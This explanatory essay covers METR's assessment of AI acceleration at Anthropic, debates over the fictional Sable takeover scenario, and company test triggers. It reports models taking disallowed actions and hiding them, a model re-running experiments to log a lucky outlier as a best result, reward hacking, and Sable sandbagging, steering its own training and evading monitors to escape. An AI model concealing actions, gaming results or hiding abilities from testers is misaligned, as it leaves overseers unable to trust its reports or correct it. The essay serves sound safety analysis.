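A single jump can produce that whole range. Anthropic later calculated that its earlier models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above their trend line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. If the second line begins two months before Mythos Preview, the old trend accounts for 2.3 points of the rise and the jump for 5.8, so the new line is about 3.6 times as steep. If it begins four and a half months before, the old trend accounts for 5.1 points, and the same jump makes the line only 2.1 times as steep. Anthropic said in April that it couldn't tell whether the steeper trend would continue.

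### Compute as a guide to ability

Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times the raw compute of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Frontier training runs had been growing 4.5x a year, and three years at that rate would have brought a 91x increase, to about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

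These Claude models were still far more capable than GPT-4. Even Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. California's frontier AI law also defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was meant to identify the most powerful systems. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it.

The statement covers "most" models, so the larger Mythos models may be exceptions. The count can also leave out compute that contributed indirectly. If Anthropic trained a smaller model on text written by Mythos, the compute that went into Mythos would not appear in the smaller model's total. Compute is still useful for comparing two models that a company trained in the same way, but it is a poor guide to how a new method will perform or how models from different years compare.

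### METR's investigation

METR normally tests finished models, but in 2026 it had rare access to the inside of Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic, but it gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

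According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the data it could see included scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

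In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

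Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but withholding the causes leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the question in dispute.

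METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main evidence is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x), at about 29 points a year compared with about 15 before.

METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It found nothing likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

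The speed-up falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from every developer in the fit. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

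### A step, a steeper slope, or both

The public record up to the spring of 2026 looks like a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. If the company's rate of progress had doubled from October 2025, a model released six months later should have been about 7 points above that line. Mythos Preview was roughly where a doubled rate would have put it, but Anthropic's ordinary models were not.

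Scores from unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, someone who saw only public models could argue for one jump followed by normal progress, but the internal scores rule that out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9x, from 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

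A jump followed by a smaller change of slope still fits the data. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. A new model takes time to affect research, because staff have to learn to use it and the next model has to be trained. When dprkay moved the change of slope to ten weeks after the jump, the ratio became 1.69.

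| Models and method | Progress compared with the old rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, before METR added the newest unreleased ones | 1.7x | Haiku 5.5 system card, as Infobae reports it |
| Claude models including unreleased ones, one change of slope | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | METR |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | Bot Mutiny |
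| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63x | dprkay |
| Jump, then a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69x | dprkay |

The two readings have fairly similar implications for planning. Six months of progress would be about 7.5 points at the old rate, 14.5 at METR's rate, and about 12 at 1.63 times the old rate. Under either reading, a developer that tested every six months would see a much larger increase between tests than it did in 2025. The readings differ mostly on what happened in February and whether to expect another jump of the same kind.

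The jump is hard to explain by better methods alone. If better methods made Mythos Preview so strong, they should also have helped Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic spent unusually little compute on Opus 4.7, as dprkay points out. The advance could also have been a scale-dependent algorithm that gave a smaller model little benefit. METR's statement about compute may not rule out a larger run either. dprkay suggests it could mean only that training compute was not growing faster than before, which would still allow one unusually big model.

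The Opus models caught up later. Leaving out Mythos models, dprkay finds that scores rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross at those rates, so both trends can't continue. dprkay interprets the faster rise as smaller models catching up because Anthropic uses Mythos to train them. That would be a one-time benefit, so treating the faster rate as permanent would overstate future progress.

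Another explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, which fits nostalgebraist's comparison of the two companies. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, likewise thinks that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up. On this view, METR compared a slow period at Anthropic with a pace that OpenAI had already reached. The 1.4x result for all developers supports this explanation.

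However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. That timing fits the explanation only if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and increased it much later. Some of the difference may also come from the tests. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top. If so, a company that concentrated on coding would accelerate on Anthropic's index but barely move on Epoch AI's.

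The evidence best fits a jump at Mythos Preview, some catching up, and a smaller but real speedup that grew during 2026. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of the year and reached about 2x only recently. The graph has few points and wide error bars, so a constant 2x rate since October 2025 remains possible.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

In April, Anthropic argued that AI could not have caused the bend in its trend. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic expected this to less than double overall progress, because researchers must still test promising ideas in large experiments, which use scarce chips. It said the gain in productivity would have to be roughly ten times larger to double progress.

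Those figures give a rough estimate if we assume that overall progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If doubling progress takes a 40x gain in productivity, the power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19, and a 4x gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. By October, staff with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which gives 1.6x by the same formula. That is close to the roughly 1.7x implied by METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x speed-up.

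The agreement could be luck, since both rest partly on people's opinions of their own productivity. METR gave little weight to the October figure because it came from quick polls on Slack. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing, and its use of a kind of question that people answer badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question Anthropic's staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

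A survey at OpenAI implies a much lower figure. OpenAI reports that researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person is 1.7 times as productive with agents. The choice was hypothetical, but giving up colleagues is more concrete than estimating a multiplier.

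Code output points in the same direction but is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this increase to estimate the gain in each researcher's output. Every economic model he tried put the gain above 2x, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed, and AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be.

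Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made large contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, a supposed discovery by the model was a person's plan that the model had carried out competently.

Increased spending and hiring are a competing explanation for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments and hiring remain possible causes. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third researcher named a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

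The share of the speed-up that AI causes matters for the testing schedule, because that part could keep growing, and tests would then have to become more frequent. Anthropic's policy therefore sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Because the estimates were so uncertain, readers could learn little from the firm public statement that the speedup was below 2.

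### Naam's evidence from real research tasks

Benchmarks may exaggerate all of this. Naam compares the time horizons predicted from capability scores with what agents achieve in ordinary work at AI companies. In real research work, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted times are roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam had already raised OpenAI's 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

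METR expected some gap because its benchmark measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who already knows the code might be ten times faster. Naam's gap is three or four times larger than that, and it widened between June and October.

His choice of an 80% success rate makes the contrast starker. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably near two hours, not 16 minutes. Success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, because even short tasks can fail for unexpected reasons. An agent that often fails can still be useful if a person can quickly see that it has failed.

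None of the data comes from Anthropic, which has published less about its agents' success than OpenAI has. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. His results are good evidence that agents cannot yet do days of research alone, but METR does not claim they can. It found that the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people. Together, the two findings suggest that the doubling applies more to well-defined tasks than to research in general.

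### Testing, restricted access and internal use

Anthropic noticed the jump during training, when early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

One day was enough to catch gross problems, but not all of them. Anthropic reported in April that early internal versions had, in rare cases, taken clearly disallowed actions and, in even rarer cases, seemed to hide them. It also found some faults in its safety process only after staff had started using the model. Late in the evaluation, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

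Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure. But it rated the risk from misalignment as very low though higher than for earlier models, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that no developer had withheld a model from the public in this way since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. Partners who maintain important software could use Mythos Preview for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of hacking but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

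Anthropic chose to hold the model back because of its hacking ability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules on dangerous models, did not require this. The formal assessment concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic waited at least two more months before making a model in this class generally available. It published a joint system card for Mythos Preview's successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Mythos Preview had reached its staff. The delay gave software makers time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

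Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, including research on later models. They found it fast but unreliable. In one session it wrote a technical tutorial with four factual errors. The user caught them one at a time, despite having asked twice for a fact-check. In another session, after it had finished trying to speed up some code, it ran about 160 more experiments on identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic did not think it was close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones.

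Restricting public access did not slow this internal work, and the pattern continued with later models. By October, Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model that they believed made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier.

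## The Sable scenario and the dispute over sudden jumps

Anthropic noticed the jump to Claude Mythos Preview while it was still training the model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a fictional company's AI, Sable, becomes far more capable than the company realises, escapes, and eventually takes over the world. Some readers who agree that AI could be dangerous found this jump too large to believe. Their objections grew into a detailed argument about how much warning a developer should expect.

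### The story

In the book, a company called Galvanic builds Sable with three features that the chatbots of 2025 lacked. It has a long-term memory, so it keeps what it learns. It reasons mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, a way of thinking that researchers call neuralese. And it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". A passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to 200,000 brains that share their memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. Nobody has used the method before, so nobody knows what Sable will be able to do when its training ends.

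Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on a set of mathematics problems. Each GPU produces a hundred lists of numbers a second, for a total of more than a trillion. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think that many words. The session uses 3.2 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. Nobody examines the model until the session ends.

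During the session, Sable thinks so much about how to think that it develops new concepts. Galvanic had trained its AIs not to escape and had checked half a dozen safety methods on earlier models, but those methods depend on the concepts that earlier models used, so an alarm that should go off fails to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an alarm for thoughts about gods who throw lightning bolts, which might work in both English and Spanish but would miss a thinker who had moved on to electricity and air pressure. As a real precedent, they note that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

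Sable then hides what it can do. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but that would attract attention, so it solves only a few of the other problems. Galvanic will train it further the next day based on its answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving those problems so that the training will make its future copies think them more often. Later it tampers with a smaller model that Galvanic is making from it, and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine.

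AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and dropped parallel scaling, partly for simplicity and partly to stay closer to existing AI. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and fine-tunes itself. AI in Context thinks that more capable versions of today's technology might be enough to cause a disaster, even without an architectural breakthrough.

### What the jump does in the book's argument

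The jump makes Galvanic's safety methods all fail at once. Each worked on the last model, and most would probably still work if Sable were only slightly different. Because of the jump, Galvanic never trains a model halfway between the harmless ones and Sable, so it doesn't know that it has reached its first critical try. The jump also leaves Sable without a rival that could expose or resist it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered readers' questions about the missing rivals on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*. They think it is realistic for one AI to be well ahead. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap, was basically alone in its class when it appeared, and so was ChatGPT. Both had competitors close behind, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small difference in a system can make an enormous difference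 in its effects. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons, and explodes if each produces 1.02. After 500 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 24,000 and the second has grown by a factor of about 20,000. Chimpanzee and human brains are also similar, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Their best guess is that at least one such boundary lies between current AIs and AIs that can develop technologies of their own.

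They also admit that one AI is easier to write about than several factions. They say their argument doesn't require a gap, and that a group of AIs could take over much as Sable does.

The examples are better evidence that a breakthrough gives a short lead than that it gives a decisive one. AlphaGo played one board game, and other companies had chatbots like ChatGPT soon afterwards. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, three competitors released their own within six months. A six-month lead would still be long enough for Sable, which does its crucial thinking in sixteen hours.

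If the book is right, a developer would see little sign of the coming jump in its capability tests. The developer would see other warnings, such as models that think about how to avoid retraining, and safety training that works in one setting but fails in another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both had happened by 2024 and that the industry carried on.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the book's scenario is more discontinuous than is likely. He puts it among the 15% most discontinuous outcomes he can imagine, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems gradually take over AI research, among the top 35%.

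His main complaint is that Galvanic's engineers are impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, although it could easily prove the Riemann Hypothesis. A company could be so wrong about its own model only if the model had improved enormously in one step, or if each generation had hidden a little more of its ability than the last. The second explanation would require earlier models that were already good at deceiving their makers but did nothing worse.

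He also doubts that the first large run with parallel scaling would use a version that works very well. Researchers usually find a poor version of a method first, and a company would scale that up for even a modest gain. The company would also have to tune the method by running it at several sizes and measuring how performance grows with the number of machines. Galvanic seems to do none of this, and it runs no serious tests of Sable's abilities.

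The value of such measurements depends on how far the company has to extrapolate. If Galvanic had tried the method on 10,000 GPUs before using 200,000, and the method's advantage grew as steeply with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, the trial would have understated the full-size gain by about 3x. Trials at several sizes would have shown the slope and let Galvanic correct for most of this error. But they would have measured only the performance Sable showed, so the curve would have been misleading if Sable was already holding back in the small runs.

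Greenblatt's remaining objections concern the world around Galvanic. He estimates that Sable's session on the mathematics problems would cost about $3 million, which is very little for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. At the $2 to $4 per GPU-hour he assumes, however, 3.2 million GPU-hours would cost between $6 million and $13 million. He argues that an AI that can do this so cheaply should be useful for many other things, and that its slightly weaker predecessors should already have changed the world. Some of them might be trustworthy enough to help with safety research. Yet the story hardly mentions them, and no other company's AI does anything important, even though AI progress later halts for a long time, giving competitors a chance to catch up.

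One reply to Greenblatt was that a smooth curve of progress is the sum of many uneven gains. This fits the record in pretraining, where two changes account for most of the known gain in efficiency. On this view, parallel scaling is an ordinary sort of invention, comparable to teaching models to write out chains of reasoning. Companies that have proved a method on a small scale often at least double the compute in the next run. Most of these steps are harmless, but many companies take them, and occasionally one will improve a model by more than its safeguards can handle. For illustration, if ten companies each took five such steps a year, and each step independently had a 2% chance of doing this, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

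The reply also noted that the book gives no dates. If Sable arrives ten years from now, overall progress is slower than in *AI 2027*, and a jump that looks huge today might be an ordinary step by then.

Greenblatt largely accepted the point about uneven gains. He agreed that a company might find a new method and scale it up quickly, but he still expected a poor version of it to come first, which makes a large unknown jump less likely. He claimed that gradual progress would substantially reduce the risk, but not that it would be safe.

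The real cases in 2024 and 2026 mostly fit Greenblatt's picture. OpenAI had o1-preview before the stronger o1, and Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through the British government's simulated network attack before Mythos Preview finished it. OpenAI's mathematical results fit less well, because the company had tested its models on unsolved problems for over a year before the breakthroughs came in quick succession.

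If Greenblatt is right, a developer should see a mediocre version of any new method before an excellent one, with measurable progress between them. Competitors should have similar results, and the economy should already rely on slightly weaker AIs. The Sable story becomes more plausible if none of these signs is present and a new method is about to go straight into a company's largest run.

### Does the argument need a jump?

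Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk* and a critic of the book, made a related objection in an exchange with one of its defenders. On her reading, Sable does several things no earlier AI in the story could do. It realises it wants new skills, changes itself during training to get them, finds a way around its training not to escape, and begins to think in a language its makers can't read. Because all this follows from a technical breakthrough, she concluded that the book's case relies on a discontinuity.

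The defender disputed most of the details. Earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and Galvanic's engineers had built neuralese into Sable deliberately. Sable also combined three advances, which the defender considered normal for a new generation of models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI added extensive training with external tools, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and large amounts of training text written by a bigger AI. The defender guessed that all of these first worked together in a single large run, and thought a jump of Sable's size might be more extreme than about 80% of likely outcomes but still plausible.

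Collier conceded that the engineers had introduced neuralese, but argued that Sable later develops a new way of encoding its thoughts that nobody expected. She also argued that no earlier model in the story could deliberately steer its own training, and the defender accepted that this ability was new.

They then discussed whether the argument holds without a sudden jump. The book describes safety methods as "clever tricks" and "shallow", and an advanced AI's abilities as "deep". It predicts that companies will keep improving AI until the deep abilities defeat the safeguards. Collier called this itself a discontinuity story, because it assumes a level of intelligence beyond which no safeguard works. She also complained that the argument relied on its adjectives. Calling the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep implies that the safeguards will fail, but we learn nothing about real AI systems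 from those labels.

The defender agreed that the book assumes such a level and thought the case for it was strong. A threshold doesn't require a jump, however, since an AI that improves by 1% a month will eventually pass any fixed level. Small steps help a developer greatly if the lessons it learns just below the threshold still apply just above it, because the last safe model is nearly the same as the first dangerous one. But if an AI's behaviour changes once it can win, the last safe model is a poor guide, however small the step.

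Collier and the defender also disagreed about past failures. The defender thought supervision methods had repeatedly broken down because the problem is hard. Collier could think of few such cases. Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users, and xAI fixed Grok after it called itself MechaHitler. She attributed some other failures to the companies' incentives. Another participant suggested reward hacking as a better example, since OpenAI and Anthropic knew before release that some of their 2025 models cheated on tasks and couldn't fix it in time. Collier replied that they could have solved it if they had made it a priority. Either way, the companies released models with a known fault, and staged scaling assumes they won't do that when the fault is dangerous.

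Several other reviewers have made Collier's complaint. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (foom is slang for an AI's sudden leap to superintelligence) contrasts this complaint with the book's claim that alignment, meaning giving an AI the goals its makers intend, would fail even if progress were gradual. The sceptics it describes think that if AI improves slowly, people can adjust its alignment as they go. The dispute has not settled how much those adjustments would teach people about an AI that no longer needs their cooperation.

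### Christiano and the slightly worse version

Greenblatt's point about poor versions has an older, more general form. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to make than the AI itself, so somebody will make it first. That version would already be extremely valuable and would give its owners nearly the same economic and military power, so the world would have changed a great deal by the time the best AI arrived.

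Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows at about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Even a slow takeoff might therefore leave a developer only a few chaotic years to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

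Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, but thinks his opponents see some reason those systems would be much less useful.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans looks like such a reason, but Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it is no surprise that they are bad at it. Humans became good at it after fairly small changes because the ability had been neglected. By contrast, AI companies work hard to make every model as useful as they can, which should leave fewer large gains to find. This argument is persuasive for abilities that companies sell but weaker for those they don't train deliberately, such as avoiding detection.

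Christiano's view also allows for uneven progress, such as yearly gains that vary by a factor of two. When Yudkowsky's side pointed to a new method for learning Atari games from little experience, Christiano guessed that it was about a 4x improvement, after 2x the year before and 4x the year before that. He didn't find this surprising.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in a discussion published in 2021. He and Christiano agree that great inventions have precursors, but Yudkowsky denies that the precursors must have large effects. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't carry passengers, and a nuclear pile that is almost critical doesn't power a city. If each neutron in a pile produces 0.98 new neutrons on average, one neutron starts a chain that totals about 50 neutrons, counting itself, and then stops. At 0.99 the total is about 100, but neither pile is much use as a source of energy.

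But anyone measuring the neutrons would have noticed the doubling. Enrico Fermi's team took such measurements while building the first reactor in 1942 and used them to predict when the pile would become critical. So even if Yudkowsky is right that the economy gives no warning, a laboratory can still get one. To get a comparable warning, an AI company would need to know which quantity to measure, as Fermi did. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores predict general performance fairly well, but nobody has a theory that predicts the value at which an AI becomes able to escape control.

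World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. If he is right, growth will reach several times its present rate before AI can do everything people can, and that warning should be hard to miss.

### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

Christiano assumes that the predecessors of powerful AI will be useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2025 that they might not be. He expects superintelligence to come from a new type of algorithm, not from language models, and he expects AI built on that algorithm to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in zero to two years. He wouldn't rule out this happening in a single training run.

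Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. With hardly any changes to this design in 100,000 years, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that researchers haven't found and that language models lack.

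He thinks it would run on one consumer graphics card, and that training it would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. A developer that sizes its scaling steps by raw compute would see nothing unusual, and regulators who watched the largest data centres would be monitoring the wrong sites.

Byrnes attributes the sudden rise to a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but, he argues, then has trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned board games without studying human play. It would be unimpressive for a long time, but once it could reach human level on its own, nothing special would stop it there. He estimates that the first impressive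 version would need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, compared with millions in *AI 2027*.

He also argues, against Christiano, that smooth progress would require something to slow the AI's improvement after it becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent. More speed, more copies and more memory would all be easy to add, and he can't think of another obstacle that would remain after hundreds of person-years of work. He doesn't accept that a great idea would already have been found if it existed, since people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases.

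Byrnes's compute estimate is the easiest part of his argument to attack. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times more memory than a consumer card has. Byrnes would answer that an algorithm needn't copy the brain connection by connection, but nobody can check this until someone finds the algorithm. Another critic, who disagreed with him about the speed of takeoff, roughly estimated that matching the computation of a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times Byrnes's estimate, but cost only about $200,000 in 2025. If the core of intelligence is as simple as Byrnes says, compute is therefore unlikely to delay it.

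The claim that language models can't go much beyond human knowledge has held up less well. OpenAI's models have since solved open mathematical problems. Byrnes's stronger claim, that language models will never conceive and run a large project such as building a billion-dollar company without help, hasn't been disproved yet. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, and so is little evidence about brain-like AI.

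Outsiders would probably see little before a jump of this kind, perhaps some papers about toy models, a few niche uses in robotics, and a research community that most people in AI ignored. Byrnes recommends having safety methods and test procedures ready while the new approach still looks useless. A group with a long lead and good secrecy could pause to test between steps, but he thinks this would stretch out the transition by months at best. In 2025, he guessed that the new algorithm would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

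### Sudden danger under steady progress

Will MacAskill, among others, has objected to the Sable story because AI has so far improved gradually, though he accepts that things could move very fast, over months to years. Defenders reply that danger can jump even if intelligence rises steadily, because people care whether an AI can outwit them, and that can change quickly.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, gives two examples of steady progress with sudden effects. Engineers improved steam engines steadily for 200 years after 1700, and for the first 120 years horses were unaffected. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Computer chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year since 1985. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

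The chess rating formula explains the shape of the change. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Program's rating compared with its opponent's | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 200 points higher | 76% |
| 400 points higher | 91% |

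Going from a 10% score to 90% takes about 760 rating points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. The ten-year reversal therefore means either that programs improved faster than their average in that decade or that the percentages are rounded. Either way, the program loses nearly every game for most of its history, then begins to win nearly every game within a fairly narrow range of ratings.

Suppose the same formula described contests between an AI and its safeguards, and each scaling step gave the AI 200 more points. A developer that recorded the AI's success rate in harmless trials would see 9%, then 24%, then 50%, which would give a clear warning at least two steps before the AI had even odds. A developer that recorded only whether the AI usually failed would see no change until the third test.

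The warning provides less margin than it appears to, because one success is enough to cause irreversible harm. An AI with a 9% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The developer would need to treat success rates of 1% or less as alarming, and rates that low are hard to measure without thousands of trials.

A takeover would also need several abilities together, such as escaping, persuading people, designing a virus and doing AI research. A modest gain in each could greatly raise the chance of completing them all, as with the steps of a long proof. But the abilities might arrive one by one, which would let researchers study each before the set was complete. This would help less if one ability lagged far behind, since the others would be very strong by the time it caught up. There may also be dangerous abilities that nobody is testing for.

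On this view, partial successes become more common beforehand, such as escape attempts that get through some of the defences or attacks that complete more of their steps each time. A company should be able to see these signs if it runs many tests and gives credit for each completed step. The exception is an AI that can tell when it is being tested and deliberately does badly, as Sable does with the Riemann Hypothesis. Steady progress then gives a developer warnings only until the AI starts to hide them, so small, clumsy deceptions in earlier models may be the most useful warning.

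## Test triggers and safety buffers in company frameworks

Developers get a warning from a model's early, clumsy failures only if they test at the right moments. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for, when they test, and what they will do if a model has one of those abilities. The first frameworks dealt with algorithmic breakthroughs by timing the tests according to effective compute. The companies have since dropped these effective-compute triggers, and the replacement rules rely more on staff judgement.

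### The first triggers

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024.

| First version | Rise in effective compute that called for tests | Other triggers | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x, including partway through training | Every three months | 6x |
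| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x (an aim, not a promise) | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", with no figure |

Only OpenAI made a breakthrough a trigger by itself. At the other two companies, a new method led to tests only if it raised effective compute far enough or if the three months had run out. OpenAI's rule had the advantage that the company could order tests without first estimating the gain. But OpenAI didn't define a "major" breakthrough, and a scale-dependent algorithm can look minor in every smaller trial before the full-size run.

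A safety buffer is the margin between the level that triggers a warning in tests and the level judged dangerous. Anthropic wanted the warning to come while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. It tested at every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly passed one round would still be 1.5x (6 ÷ 4) below the dangerous level at the next.

### A 16x run under a 4x rule

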